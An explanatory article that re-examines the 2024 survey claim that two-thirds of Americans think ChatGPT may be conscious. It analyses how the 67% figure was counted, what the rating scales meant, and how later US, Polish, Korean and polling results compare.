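# The 2024 survey claim that two-thirds of Americans think ChatGPT may be conscious

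## What the survey asked and what the 67% counts

In April 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a survey of 300 US adults and reported that 67% of them gave ChatGPT some possibility of having conscious experiences. Most readers have seen a stronger version of this result. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, for example, opens with the claim that most people believe systems like ChatGPT "have conscious experiences just like humans".

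The researchers claimed much less than that. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) write in the abstract of *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* that most of the people they surveyed would grant large language models "some possibility of phenomenal consciousness". Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on text to produce text. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to see, feel or hurt. A thermostat, for example, reacts to cold but presumably doesn't feel it.

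Attribution is a person's judgement that something has a mental state, whether or not the judgement is correct. *AI models as consciousness attributors*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes whether a system is conscious from whether people think it is, because the cues that sway people, such as emotional language, need not be the properties that would make a system conscious. A survey of this kind is therefore evidence about what people think, and its result doesn't show whether ChatGPT is conscious.

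"Folk psychological" in the paper's title refers to the way ordinary people explain behaviour by thoughts and feelings. People do this with chatbots all the time. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* gives the example of a user who predicts ChatGPT's next answer by picturing a helpful, honest assistant with beliefs and goals, which works rather well. Colombatto and Fleming were interested in whether people also think the assistant feels anything, which is a separate question.

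Colombatto is an assistant professor of psychology at the University of Waterloo in Canada. PRISM's *Clara Colombatto* (2025), the page for an interview on a machine consciousness podcast, describes her field as the perception of other minds, including the minds people seem to see in triangles bouncing around a screen. Fleming is a professor of cognitive neuroscience at University College London.

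### How the survey ran

Colombatto and Fleming collected the answers in July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT came out. They used a stratified sample, recruiting set proportions of people from different groups. The sample roughly matched the US population in gender and age, according to *Tool or conscious entity* (McKenzie, 2024), an interview with Colombatto in Waterloo's student newspaper. That doesn't ensure that it matched in education, religion or enthusiasm for technology, any of which could affect how someone answers.

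Participants reported how often they used AI tools and read a short description of ChatGPT. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) includes the description used in a follow-up a year later. It introduces ChatGPT as a chatbot from OpenAI, explains what GPT stands for, mentions its "detailed and articulate responses" and says it had gained over 100 million users by January 2023. Since the text stops at that date, the first survey may well have used the same description or one close to it. The description doesn't hint at whether ChatGPT has feelings, but praising its answers as articulate is not perfectly neutral when people are about to rate its mind.

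Participants then rated ChatGPT's capacity for phenomenal consciousness on a scale from 1 to 100. The 2025 paper, which describes the measure as the same one, labels 1 as "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and 100 as "clearly has conscious experiences". It gives no labels for the numbers in between. Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of various other mental states.

### Everyone above 1

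Of the participants, 33% chose 1, the lowest point on the scale. The 67% includes everyone who chose a higher number, so a person who picked 2 counts as much as a person who picked 100.

Very different sets of answers could have put the share who allowed some possibility of consciousness at 67%. If those people had all answered 2 and everyone else had answered 1, the average for the whole sample would have been 1.67. If they had all answered 100 instead, it would have been 67.33. The actual average, which Colombatto and colleagues give in the 2025 paper, was 25.56.

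That average limits how many people can have leaned towards yes. Let p be the share of participants who answered 51 or more. Each of them adds at least 51 to the total and everyone else adds at least 1, so the average must be at least

1 × (1 − p) + 51 × p = 1 + 50p.

Because the average was 25.56, the share of respondents who answered 51 or higher can be at most 24.56/50, or about 49%. Most respondents therefore answered in the lower half of the scale. The true share above 50 was very probably well below 49%, because reaching that limit would require nearly half the sample to answer exactly 51 and everyone else to answer 1. By the same reasoning, at most a third can have answered 76 or higher, and at most a quarter can have answered 100.

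Excluding the third of the sample who answered 1, the average among the remaining 67% is about 38, or (25.56 − 0.33)/0.67. On average, even this group put ChatGPT nearer to "clearly does not" than to "clearly has".

Sampling error is a smaller worry. For a share of 67% among 300 people, it is about 5 points either way (1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33/300) ≈ 0.053), or a range of 62% to 72%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the formula assumes a random sample of the population, and study volunteers are not quite that. Still, if Colombatto and Fleming had asked every adult in the country the same question that July, most would probably have chosen a rating above 1, though it is much harder to infer their beliefs from that.

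Other researchers count the same way. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) reports an online survey in which 123 people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that AI could experience subjective consciousness. Eleven people (8.94%) chose 1, "completely unlikely", and nineteen chose 5. The paper counts all 112 who didn't choose 1 as thinking that AI could be conscious in some way, and concludes that a majority believe in the possibility. But the 112 include everyone who chose 2, the obvious answer for someone who thinks it unlikely, and everyone who chose 3, the obvious answer for someone who has no idea.

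Colombatto and Fleming included the qualification in their published abstract. In their November 2023 preprint, *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, they wrote that a majority were willing to "attribute phenomenological consciousness to LLMs", with no mention of possibility. They also softened "important implications" for the legal and ethical status of AI to "potential implications" in the published version. The sample was the same size in both. The data support the published wording but not the preprint's, because somebody who answers 5 out of 100 has allowed for a possibility, and it would be odd to describe that person as attributing consciousness to ChatGPT.

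### What an answer of 20 could mean

A participant who answers 20 may think there is roughly a one-in-five chance that ChatGPT has experiences. She may instead be fairly sure that it has faint experiences, a fifth of what a person has. Or she may think the answer is no but dislike choosing the very end of a scale, especially one labeled with the word "clearly", when she doesn't understand the machine.

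The labels fit the first interpretation better, in which the number expresses how likely it is that ChatGPT is conscious, because "clearly" describes how evident something is. On a literal reading, a participant convinced that ChatGPT has only faint experience should answer 100. Live Science explained the scale this way, with 100 as absolute confidence that ChatGPT was conscious and 1 as absolute confidence that it was not. The phrase "some possibility" in the abstract also fits this interpretation.

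Elsewhere, though, the researchers treat the same numbers as amounts of consciousness. In their conclusions, Colombatto and Fleming write that participants gave ChatGPT "varying degrees" of consciousness. Colombatto told McKenzie that the 67% ranged from people who attribute "a little bit of consciousness" to people willing to say ChatGPT is as conscious as a human. The end labels don't mention humans. If the researchers switch between chances and amounts when they describe the survey, participants probably did so when they answered it, in which case the average of 25.56 mixes two different quantities.

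Reluctance to choose an extreme hardly affects the average, since a person who answers 4 when she means 1 shifts it by a hundredth of a point. It matters far more for the 67%, which counts everyone who answered above 1. A careful skeptic, such as a neuroscientist who put the chance that ChatGPT has experiences at 3%, would also be counted if she followed the labels, because they would require an answer above 1.

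According to Live Science, the researchers cautioned that non-experts do not understand phenomenal consciousness the way a neuroscientist or psychologist would. The word "conscious" also has several everyday meanings. Sytsma and Snater's *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"* collects definitions from online dictionaries, including being awake, being aware of what one is doing, and acting deliberately. A chatbot that keeps track of a conversation might seem to meet one or two of these definitions without feeling anything.

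Justin Sytsma and Melissa Snater's study belongs to experimental philosophy, which uses surveys to test how ordinary people apply the ideas that philosophers argue about. They asked participants to imagine that scientists had scanned them and built an android duplicate with a perfect computer simulation of their brain inside. Participants then rated claims about what the duplicate would be capable of, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). The 482 people who judged the android agreed fairly readily that it would see colours, with an average of 5.61, but their average was barely above neutral, at 4.25, on whether it would feel pain when injured, though philosophers usually treat seeing a colour and feeling a pain as equally good examples of phenomenal consciousness. The claim that the android would be conscious averaged 4.70.

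Participants also gave the android 5.50 for experiencing sights and sounds. That rating is harder to reconcile with a shared concept than the one for seeing colours, which people may have taken to mean telling colours apart, as a camera can. An android copy of oneself is very different from a text interface, so we can learn little about ChatGPT from how high these ratings were. The gap between the ratings for colour and pain matters more, because it suggests that when Colombatto and Fleming asked about conscious experiences, one participant may have been rating something like awareness of surroundings while another was rating the capacity to suffer.

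### Feelings, reasoning and frequency of use

Participants' ratings of other mental states help somewhat in working out what they had in mind. Psychologists find that such ratings tend to fall into two groups. People who credit a being with fear usually credit it with pleasure as well, and people who credit it with planning usually credit it with memory. Colombatto and colleagues call the groups experience, which covers feelings and sensations, and intelligence, which covers reasoning, memory and planning. The distinction matters little for a human adult, but an LLM's two scores differ widely. In the 2024 follow-up, ChatGPT averaged 59 out of 100 on intelligence and 12 on experience.

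In the 2023 survey, participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to credit it with more of the mental states that go with experience. Colombatto and Fleming took this as a sign that the consciousness ratings were robust. The follow-up supports their interpretation. Its consciousness ratings rose with ratings of both experience and intelligence, but were much more strongly correlated with experience. A statistical model that predicted consciousness ratings from intelligence alone fitted the answers far worse than one that used experience alone.

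This is decent evidence that people who said "conscious" didn't just mean "clever". It is weaker evidence on whether they were avoiding the end of the scale. Someone who won't click 1 for consciousness probably won't click 1 for guilt or resentment either. Since most ratings for feelings are near the bottom of the scale, that habit alone could make them correlate with the consciousness ratings. It would have little effect on the intelligence ratings, because most people rated intelligence well above the minimum. The habit could explain some of the correlation but seems unlikely to explain all of it, since some participants must have answered well up the scale to bring the average to 25.56.

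Survey respondents who used tools like ChatGPT more often gave it higher ratings for consciousness. Colombatto told McKenzie that she and Fleming had expected the opposite, because they thought frequent users would come to see a chatbot as a tool. She also said they did not know the causal direction. Frequent conversation may make ChatGPT seem more conscious, or people who already find it conscious may be more willing to talk to it. A general enthusiasm for technology could also explain both the use and the ratings.

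A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment can do better. Colombatto and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone found that people credited ChatGPT with more mental capacities after seeing as few as three of its answers. So contact can raise the ratings, at least over a few minutes. Studies that follow the same people over time could test whether months of daily use have the same effect, and McKenzie lists such studies among the work still to be done.

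## The same question asked again in the United States and Poland

In July and August 2024, Colombatto and Fleming, joined by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, surveyed a new group of Americans. They mainly wanted to know whether people who think ChatGPT is conscious also take more of its advice. But they asked the same consciousness question on the same scale from 1 to 100, so the study also repeats the 2023 survey.

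The researchers recruited 500 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and used census figures to match the sample to the population in age and gender. After exclusions, 410 people remained, with an average age of 47. The researchers preregistered the study, filing their planned analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

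Each participant did two tasks in random order. In one, they rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and then for 20 other mental states, ten related to intelligence (such as planning and memory) and ten related to experience (such as fear and relief). In the other, they answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had answered the questions earlier, and it was right about 62% of the time, no better than the participants did by themselves.

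### A median of 6

Of the 410 participants, 175 (42.7%) gave ChatGPT a 1 for consciousness, the lowest possible rating. The other 57% rated it higher, compared with 67% the year before. The average rating fell from 25.56 to 21.51.

The median answer was 6, so half of the participants answered 6 or lower. If the numbers measure how likely people think it is that ChatGPT is conscious, the typical respondent thinks it very unlikely.

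Only 175 of the 205 people in the lower half of the sample chose 1, so at least 30 must have answered between 2 and 6. They are included in the 57% who answered above 1. If they had chosen 1 instead, that share would have been at most 50%, which is not a majority.

The average, 21.51, is more than three times the median because some people gave much higher answers. The upper half of the sample averaged about 42, and at least one person answered 100. So there was a big group at or near the bottom of the scale and a smaller one spread over the rest, and the average doesn't describe either group very well.

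### Why the share fell

Two samples will rarely give exactly the same percentage, even if nobody's opinion has changed. For samples of 300 and 410, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points:

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33/300 + 0.573 × 0.427/410) ≈ 0.072.

The measured fall was about 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The true size of the fall is much less certain, because the data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 17 points.

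Nearly all of the change came from fewer people answering above 1, which meant allowing some possibility of consciousness. Those who did rated that possibility about as highly as before, with an average of about 38 in 2023 and about 37 in 2024, or (21.51 − 0.427)/0.573.

Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the two samples contained different kinds of people. They doubt that a year of using ChatGPT made Americans more skeptical, since the 2023 survey linked more use with higher ratings. Their explanation is reasonable, and they offer it only as speculation. But if two samples with similar proportions of men, women and age groups can differ by 10 points for reasons nobody has identified, the usual margin of 5 points around the original 67% is too narrow.

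The quiz, which the 2023 survey didn't have, probably doesn't explain the lower ratings. Watching ChatGPT get populations wrong could have made it seem less conscious, but people who took the quiz first gave an average consciousness rating of 24.18, compared with 18.71 among people who gave their ratings first. This difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers' Bayesian analysis found no clear evidence for it, so it doesn't establish that the quiz raised the ratings. The 201 people who rated ChatGPT before seeing any advice are the closest match to the 2023 participants, and their average was almost 7 points lower than in 2023.

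Exclusions may matter more. During the quiz, the researchers occasionally asked which option ChatGPT had just chosen, and they dropped 82 people who got fewer than 70% of these questions right. There were about four such questions per person, so two mistakes were usually enough to be excluded. Someone who clicks carelessly on a 100-point scale will rarely land on exactly 1, so removing careless people should lower the share of answers above 1. If all 82 had answered above 1, including them would raise that share from 57% to 64%. The true effect was probably smaller, and the 2023 survey may have had its own attention checks. Still, these routine exclusions could account for several points of the fall.

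### Companion apps and exposure to chatbots

The 2023 survey found that more frequent users of tools like ChatGPT rated it as more conscious. In the 2024 follow-up, Colombatto and colleagues asked separately about three kinds of AI: digital assistants such as Siri, general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and social AI (companion chatbots) such as Replika or Character AI.

Only the use of social AI was clearly linked to the consciousness ratings. Participants reported how often they used it on an eight-option scale from never to more than once a day, and each step up went with a rating 4.5 points higher (B = 4.50), a difference of more than 30 points between the two ends. For general chatbots, the difference was 0.30 points per step, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.66), and for digital assistants it was practically zero. At least half of the participants had never used social AI.

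The 2023 and 2024 analyses measured different things, so the later result doesn't show that the earlier one failed to replicate. In 2024, the researchers put use of chatbots, social AI and digital assistants into one statistical model. The figure of 0.30 therefore compares people who differ in how much they use chatbots but use social AI and digital assistants equally often. Suppose that heavy users of ChatGPT are also more likely to use Replika, and that only Replika use is linked to higher ratings. A survey that asked about ChatGPT alone would still find higher ratings among heavy ChatGPT users. In a model that included both kinds of use, the whole link would be with Replika.

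So the 2023 correlation could be real and still have little to do with ChatGPT. The follow-up is evidence against a separate link with chatbot use, since the Bayesian analysis favoured a model without it by about six to one. A modest link is still possible, because the confidence interval extends up to 1.60 points per step, or about 11 points over the whole range.

Neither survey can show whether using social AI raises the ratings, because people who already suspect that chatbots have feelings may be more likely to want one as a friend. An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide what each participant sees.

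*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind. Participants watched a short video presenting LLMs as companions, machines or tools, or watched no video, and then rated how far LLMs possessed 40 mental capacities. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings for thought and emotion than the other groups did, and the machine and tool videos had no effect. This fits the result for social AI fairly well. If one video can change the ratings, regular use of an app sold as a companion might too, although the experiment didn't test that.

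*Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023), a preprint by Oliver Jacobs, Farid Pazhoohi and Alan Kingstone, reports that a few of ChatGPT's answers can raise people's ratings of its mind. It came out four months before Colombatto and Fleming ran their first survey. The three later published a journal article, *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (2026), and one of them describes the work in a Psychology Today column, reposted by QOSHE as *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026). In four experiments with the LLMs ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude, some participants read a few sample answers and others chatted with the system. Afterwards, they tended to credit it with more mind.

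Reading samples sometimes had a larger effect than chatting. According to the column, many people who chatted asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine, while the samples showed humour and creativity. This may help explain why frequent chatbot use had so little to do with consciousness ratings in the 2024 follow-up. Someone can ask ChatGPT for spreadsheet formulas every day without seeing the kind of responses that make a machine seem to have feelings.

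These experiments call for caution for two reasons. First, they measured agency (the capacity to think, plan and act) and experience, but according to the column, experience rose only "in some cases". Consciousness ratings go mostly with experience, so a rise in agency alone might barely affect them. Second, people may change an answer just because they are asked twice. In a related study by the same team, *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), participants' ratings of their own minds also rose after they read an LLM's answers. A general drift towards higher numbers can't fully explain those results, since the same people became less inclined to see thinking and feeling as uniquely human.

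### Consciousness ratings and trust

People who think ChatGPT is conscious might be more easily persuaded by it. Colombatto and colleagues could observe persuasion directly in the quiz, where ChatGPT's supposed choice differed from the participant's own on about 39% of the questions. Participants switched to ChatGPT's choice in 58% of those cases.

People who gave higher consciousness ratings did not switch more often. The correlation was slightly negative (r = −0.10), and in the Bayesian analysis, the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. It is unclear whether there is a real negative link. The conventional test was just significant (p = 0.043), but the researchers had recruited more participants after finding the result inconclusive in the first 200, which, as they acknowledge, makes a conventional test less reliable. Their Bayesian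 comparison between no correlation and a correlation in either direction was inconclusive.

Consciousness ratings were positively correlated with how much participants said they trusted ChatGPT's advice in general (r = 0.25), and more weakly with how much they said they trusted its advice on the quiz (r = 0.11). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may express trust but act with more caution. Another possible explanation is that some people give high numbers on any rating scale, which would link two sets of ratings without affecting what anyone does in a quiz. That habit can't fully explain the trust answers, though, because people who said they trusted ChatGPT did take more of its advice.

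Participants who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often. Among people who credited it with almost no feelings, each 10-point increase in the intelligence rating was associated with about 3 percentage points more switching. Participants who credited it with more experience took its advice somewhat less often. The researchers suggest that a machine with emotions may seem volatile or biased, and so a poor source of facts. Since consciousness ratings rise with both intelligence and experience, the two effects may largely cancel out, leaving a correlation close to zero between consciousness ratings and advice-taking. Consistent with this, frequent users of social AI rated ChatGPT as more conscious but followed its advice less.

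These results come from a single task that used factual questions. Whether ChatGPT can feel anything has no obvious bearing on whether it can correctly state the population of Colombia. Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that emotions could matter more in advice about relationships or mental health. Participants also had little reason to be careful, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. Consciousness was again measured with a single question, which left the same ambiguity as in 2023 about whether people were rating how likely ChatGPT is to be conscious or how conscious it is. The study is good evidence against the idea that people defer to ChatGPT on factual questions because they think it is conscious, but it tells us little about how a lonely person would respond to personal advice from Replika.

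### The Polish survey

*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* describes a much larger repeat in Poland, with 1,736 members of a nationally distributed online panel. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and 74% gave a rating above 1.

| Survey | People | Share above 1 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2023 | 300 | 67% | ±5 points |
| United States, July and August 2024 | 410 | 57% | ±5 points |
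| Poland | 1,736 | 74% | ±2 points |

According to the paper's abstract, the Polish result closely mirrors earlier US findings. That is fair for the 2023 survey, although the 7-point gap is slightly larger than sampling error would explain. It is wrong for the 2024 follow-up, which was 17 points below the Polish result. Still, I would be wary of concluding that Poles are more inclined than Americans to see a mind in ChatGPT.

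The two American samples differ by 10 points even though they share a country and a language, and translation may slightly change the question's meaning.

Differences within the Polish sample were small. Older and more educated people were slightly more skeptical, and right-leaning people gave slightly higher ratings. To explain why so many people answered above 1, the paper draws on the psychologist Nicholas Epley's model of why people treat objects as human. It suggests that most people don't know how LLMs work, that the systems behave much like humans, and that some users lack company. The slight skepticism of educated people fits the first explanation, but only loosely, because many degrees, such as law or history, don't cover how LLMs work. The American link with social AI would fit the last if lonely people are more likely to download Replika.

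The Polish survey had 1,736 participants, which makes it very unlikely that the original majority was a fluke of one small American sample. In all three surveys, more than half of the participants answered above the lowest point of the scale. But a larger sample only reduces sampling error. The counting rule is the same, so the 74%, like the 67%, doesn't show how far up the scale people answered. The median is known for the 2024 follow-up, where it was 6 even though most participants answered above the lowest point.

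## What surveys find when they ask in other ways

Someone who rates ChatGPT's consciousness at 6 out of 100 is part of the 67%. The same person would presumably answer no to a yes-or-no question about whether ChatGPT is conscious. Other researchers and pollsters have used yes-or-no questions, percentages and shorter scales, and have reported shares from 7% to over 90%.

### Yes, no or not sure

The Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, 20% of US adults said some AIs were already sentient and 10% said ChatGPT was, according to the institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*. Respondents could answer yes, no or not sure, and the percentages are shares of all respondents, including the unsure.

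Sentience usually means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It is slightly narrower than phenomenal consciousness, because a being that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious without being sentient. The researchers gave participants a definition with the relevant questions.

The institute surveyed 1,169 adults between April and June 2023 and another 1,099 in a supplementary survey that ended in July, the month Colombatto and Fleming collected their answers. The institute's figure for ChatGPT was 10% and Colombatto and Fleming's was 67%, although both came from the same country at almost the same time.

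Both results can be right. Suppose 10% of Colombatto and Fleming's participants were convinced ChatGPT was conscious and answered 90, while 33% answered 1. For the overall average to be the actual 25.56, the other 57% would have to average about 28 ((25.56 − 9 − 0.33)/0.57). People who answer 28 on a scale from "clearly does not" to "clearly has" would mostly say "no" or "not sure" if those were the options.

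It is less obvious why twice as many people said yes about "some AIs" as about ChatGPT. Some may have been thinking of robots, or of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who made news in 2022 by suggesting that one of the company's systems was sentient. A question about AI in general also covers systems respondents have never seen, including any they imagine technology companies keep in their laboratories. The 10% figure is therefore the better comparison for a survey about ChatGPT.

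*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports that the people who answered the supplementary survey's sentience questions also rated 14 capacities of current LLMs. The researchers concluded from these ratings that people "perceived some mind in LLMs". But the overall score averages all 14 capacities, and only two of them, "experiencing emotions" and "having feelings", are plainly about feeling anything, so this result is not directly comparable with the 10% figure. The others include thinking analytically, being rational and being friendly with humans. A participant who gave an LLM the bottom rating for emotions and feelings and the top rating for the other twelve capacities would still produce a score six-sevenths of the way up the scale.

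Pauketat and colleagues analysed which of the participants' ratings rose and fell together. Ratings of emotions and feelings formed a group separate from reasoning and friendliness, and from power-seeking and goal-setting. Self-awareness, which is close to what many people mean by "conscious", did not fit clearly into any group.

Scales and yes-or-no questions also showed different trends over time. The Sentience Institute found that Americans rated AIs significantly higher on a scale of mind in 2023 than in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, but the share who said yes when asked whether any existing AI was sentient stayed about the same. A scale can record a small shift in opinion, but someone who goes from thinking sentience very unlikely to thinking it fairly unlikely will answer "no" both times.

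### A poll with six answers

The polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens how likely it is that some AI systems "will eventually develop consciousness". In the poll, which ran from 31 March to 2 April, 7% chose "They already have", 27% were not sure, and the rest chose one of four answers about whether it would happen.

YouGov (2025) asked 3,516 US adults the question on 30 April 2025, and 10% chose the first of the six answers. If that answer was "They already have", as it was in 2026, the share choosing it fell by 3 points between the two surveys. Rounding and sampling error could account for most of such a small change.

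The question's wording may lower the number. Someone who suspects that today's chatbots are slightly conscious, but expects something far more impressive later, could reasonably choose "Definitely will happen". The 7% is best understood as the share convinced enough to pick the one answer that contradicts the question's premise.

### Percentages from the public and from AI researchers

A 20 on Colombatto and Fleming's scale could mean either a one-in-five chance of consciousness or a small amount of it. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) by asking for a probability. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, and 838 US adults, 825 of whom they included in the analysis. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one perceives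 the world and feels things such as pleasure and pain.

About half of each group estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates, starting with 2024. The rest estimated when that probability would reach certain levels, so they gave no figure for the present. The researchers dropped inconsistent forecasts, such as those giving a higher probability for 2024 than for 2034.

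| Chance that such a system existed in 2024 | US adults (368) | AI researchers (265) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 5% | 1% |
| Upper quartile | 25% | 10% |
| Average | 16% | 12% |

The typical member of the public thought it very unlikely that AI already had subjective experience in 2024, and the typical AI researcher thought it close to impossible. The median for the researchers was 1%, so at least 133 of the 265 gave a probability above zero. If we count these answers the way Colombatto and Fleming counted theirs, a majority of AI researchers also grant some possibility of this. But it would be strange to report that most AI researchers think AI may be conscious when half of them put the chance at 1% or less.

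This counts against the Polish study's suggestion that many people answer above 1 because they don't know how LLMs work. Ignorance may well raise some people's estimates, and the public's median was higher. But many people who build or study such systems for a living also don't answer zero, presumably because they know that nobody has a settled theory of consciousness.

The AI researchers learned from their invitations only that the survey was about AI, so a special interest in machine consciousness can't have led them to open it. But only about 6% of those who received an invitation took part, and researchers who take a half-hour survey could differ from the rest in other ways.

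The public's answers to Dreksler and colleagues are close to those in the 2024 follow-up by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, who recruited from the same website about two months later. Dreksler and colleagues found a median of 5% on a scale that starts at 0. The follow-up found a median of 6 on a scale that starts at 1, so both medians are five points above the bottom of their scales. Dreksler and colleagues asked about any AI system rather than ChatGPT, and the match could be accidental, but it is some support for reading the ratings of ChatGPT as probabilities.

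Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident respondents would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%, coincidentally the same number as the 2024 survey's well-known figure. Most people who allow some possibility of AI consciousness think it is far less likely than that.

One weakness of a percentage scale is that people without an opinion still have to give a number. When YouGov asked whether humans would be able to know if AI systems became conscious, 46% said they were not sure. Dreksler and colleagues asked the public a similar question on a scale from 0 to 100% likelihood and got a median of 60%, with half of the answers between 40% and 80%. Many of the answers near the middle probably came from people who would have told YouGov they were "not sure". When researchers ask about ChatGPT's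 consciousness and count every answer above the lowest as "some possibility", they include everyone who chose a middle number because they were unsure.

### A scale with five points

The highest share comes from *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, which surveyed 123 people in South Korea. They first read 99 passages written by Claude 3 Opus, an LLM from Anthropic, and rated how conscious each one made the model seem. The table shows how likely they then thought it was that the model had subjective consciousness.

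| Rating | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (completely unlikely) | 11 | 9% |
| 2 | 18 | 15% |
| 3 | 37 | 30% |
| 4 | 38 | 31% |
| 5 | 19 | 15% |

Of the 112 people who make up the paper's "over 90%", 55 chose 2 or 3, so almost half were at or below the midpoint. Counting only the people above the midpoint lowers the share from 91% to 46%.

The lowest point also means something different on a five-point scale than on a scale from 1 to 100. A person who thinks there is a 3% chance that Claude is conscious can enter about 3 on the longer scale. On the five-point scale, she must choose between 1, "completely unlikely", which overstates her confidence that it isn't, and 2, which would be about 25% if the points were evenly spaced. Two people with the same opinion could choose differently, and one would be counted as a skeptic and the other as open to AI consciousness.

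The counting rule explains only part of the difference. The average rating was 3.3, slightly above the midpoint, so these participants were more inclined than the Americans to see consciousness in an LLM.

The 99 passages are probably a large part of the reason. The researchers picked them from longer conversations, and participants read all of them before giving their overall rating. In separate statistical models for each participant, passages in which Claude reflected on itself were associated with higher ratings for 39 people, and passages in which it expressed emotion were associated with higher ratings for 35. Passages heavy on factual knowledge were associated with lower ratings for 39. Reading dozens of passages, including some in which a machine describes its inner life, puts people in a different frame of mind than reading a short description of ChatGPT.

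The sample was also unusual. About 94% had a university degree, 87% had used an LLM chatbot and only seven people were 50 or older. Those who knew more about LLMs or used them more tended to give higher overall ratings (correlations of 0.34 and 0.31). The 2023 American survey found a similar link with frequent use. These correlations are another reason to doubt that ignorance of the technology makes people answer above the lowest point on the scale.

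### Future and imaginary systems

Many surveys about AI consciousness cover future systems, and their results are easy to confuse with opinions about ChatGPT. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the public's median estimate was a 30% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and a 60% chance by 2100. The AI researchers' medians were 25% and 70%. In the 2026 YouGov poll, 33% said AI consciousness definitely or probably will happen, and 33% said it definitely or probably won't.

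Lucius Caviola, a social scientist at the University of Cambridge and one of Dreksler's co-authors, says in PRISM's 2025 interview *A Future with Digital Minds?* that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. This is hard to reconcile with the 67%, since anyone who thinks ChatGPT might be conscious now should also think AI consciousness is possible. It is nearly as hard to reconcile with the forecasts he and Dreksler collected, in which the public's median probability that AI would never have subjective experience was only 25%.

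I suspect people treat these as different kinds of question. Many will say that something is impossible in principle if it strikes them as absurd. But when asked for a number, the same people may give it a small probability in case they are wrong, or a large one if the date is 2100. Few will have checked whether their two answers are consistent.

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, a preprint, reports five preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,455 participants imagined interacting with future AI systems that looked, behaved and functioned just like humans. Participants also rated other beings, which provides a point of comparison that the ChatGPT surveys lacked. On average, they rated even the most advanced AI about the same as an ant, and far below a chimpanzee or a human.

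Several things raised the ratings:

- experts endorsing the claim that the system was conscious
- an emotional connection formed during the interaction
- a physical body
- a description of the system as an exact digital copy of a human brain
- a story in which a human gradually turned into the AI and kept their memories and other psychological traits, which had the largest effect

The last of these may help explain why Sytsma and Snater's participants were fairly willing to attribute experiences to an android with a simulation of their own brain. People seem much readier to believe that a machine has experiences if it used to be a person.

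Many participants rated the more advanced AI systems near the bottom of the scale, and many others rated them near the top, so the average rating, which was at the level of an ant, may describe an opinion that few of them hold.

The public can expect conscious AI by 2100 and also rate a perfect imitation of a human at about the level of an ant without contradiction, at least if people think ants feel something. Dreksler and colleagues asked for the chance that some AI system would have any subjective experience at all, however faint. The preprint's comparison with animals is about how much consciousness a particular system has. A person could be confident that some machine will eventually feel something and still expect it to feel very little.

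### The results side by side

The table leaves out the questions about future systems.

| Form of question | System | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 (Colombatto and Fleming) | ChatGPT | July 2023 | 300 US adults | 67% above 1 |
| 1 to 100 (Colombatto and colleagues) | ChatGPT | July and August 2024 | 410 US adults | 57% above 1, median 6 |
| Yes, no or not sure (Sentience Institute) | ChatGPT | 2023 | Over 1,000 US adults | 10% yes |
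| Yes, no or not sure (Sentience Institute) | Some AI | 2023 | Over 1,000 US adults | 20% yes |
| Probability (Dreksler and colleagues) | Any AI | May 2024 | 368 US adults | Median 5% |
| Probability (Dreksler and colleagues) | Any AI | May 2024 | 265 AI researchers | Median 1% |
| 1 to 5 (*Identifying Features*) | Claude 3 Opus | Published 2025 | 123 South Korean adults | 91% above 1, 46% above 3 |
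| Six answers (YouGov) | Some AI | March and April 2026 | 1,099 US citizens | 7% "They already have" |

The gap between 67% and 10% for ChatGPT in 2023 is too large to be explained by differences between the samples. Two similar American samples did differ by 10 points on an identical question, but this gap is 57 points. The date doesn't explain it either. The remaining explanation is the question itself. The Sentience Institute asked about sentience instead of consciousness, and it offered "yes", "no" and "not sure" instead of a scale.

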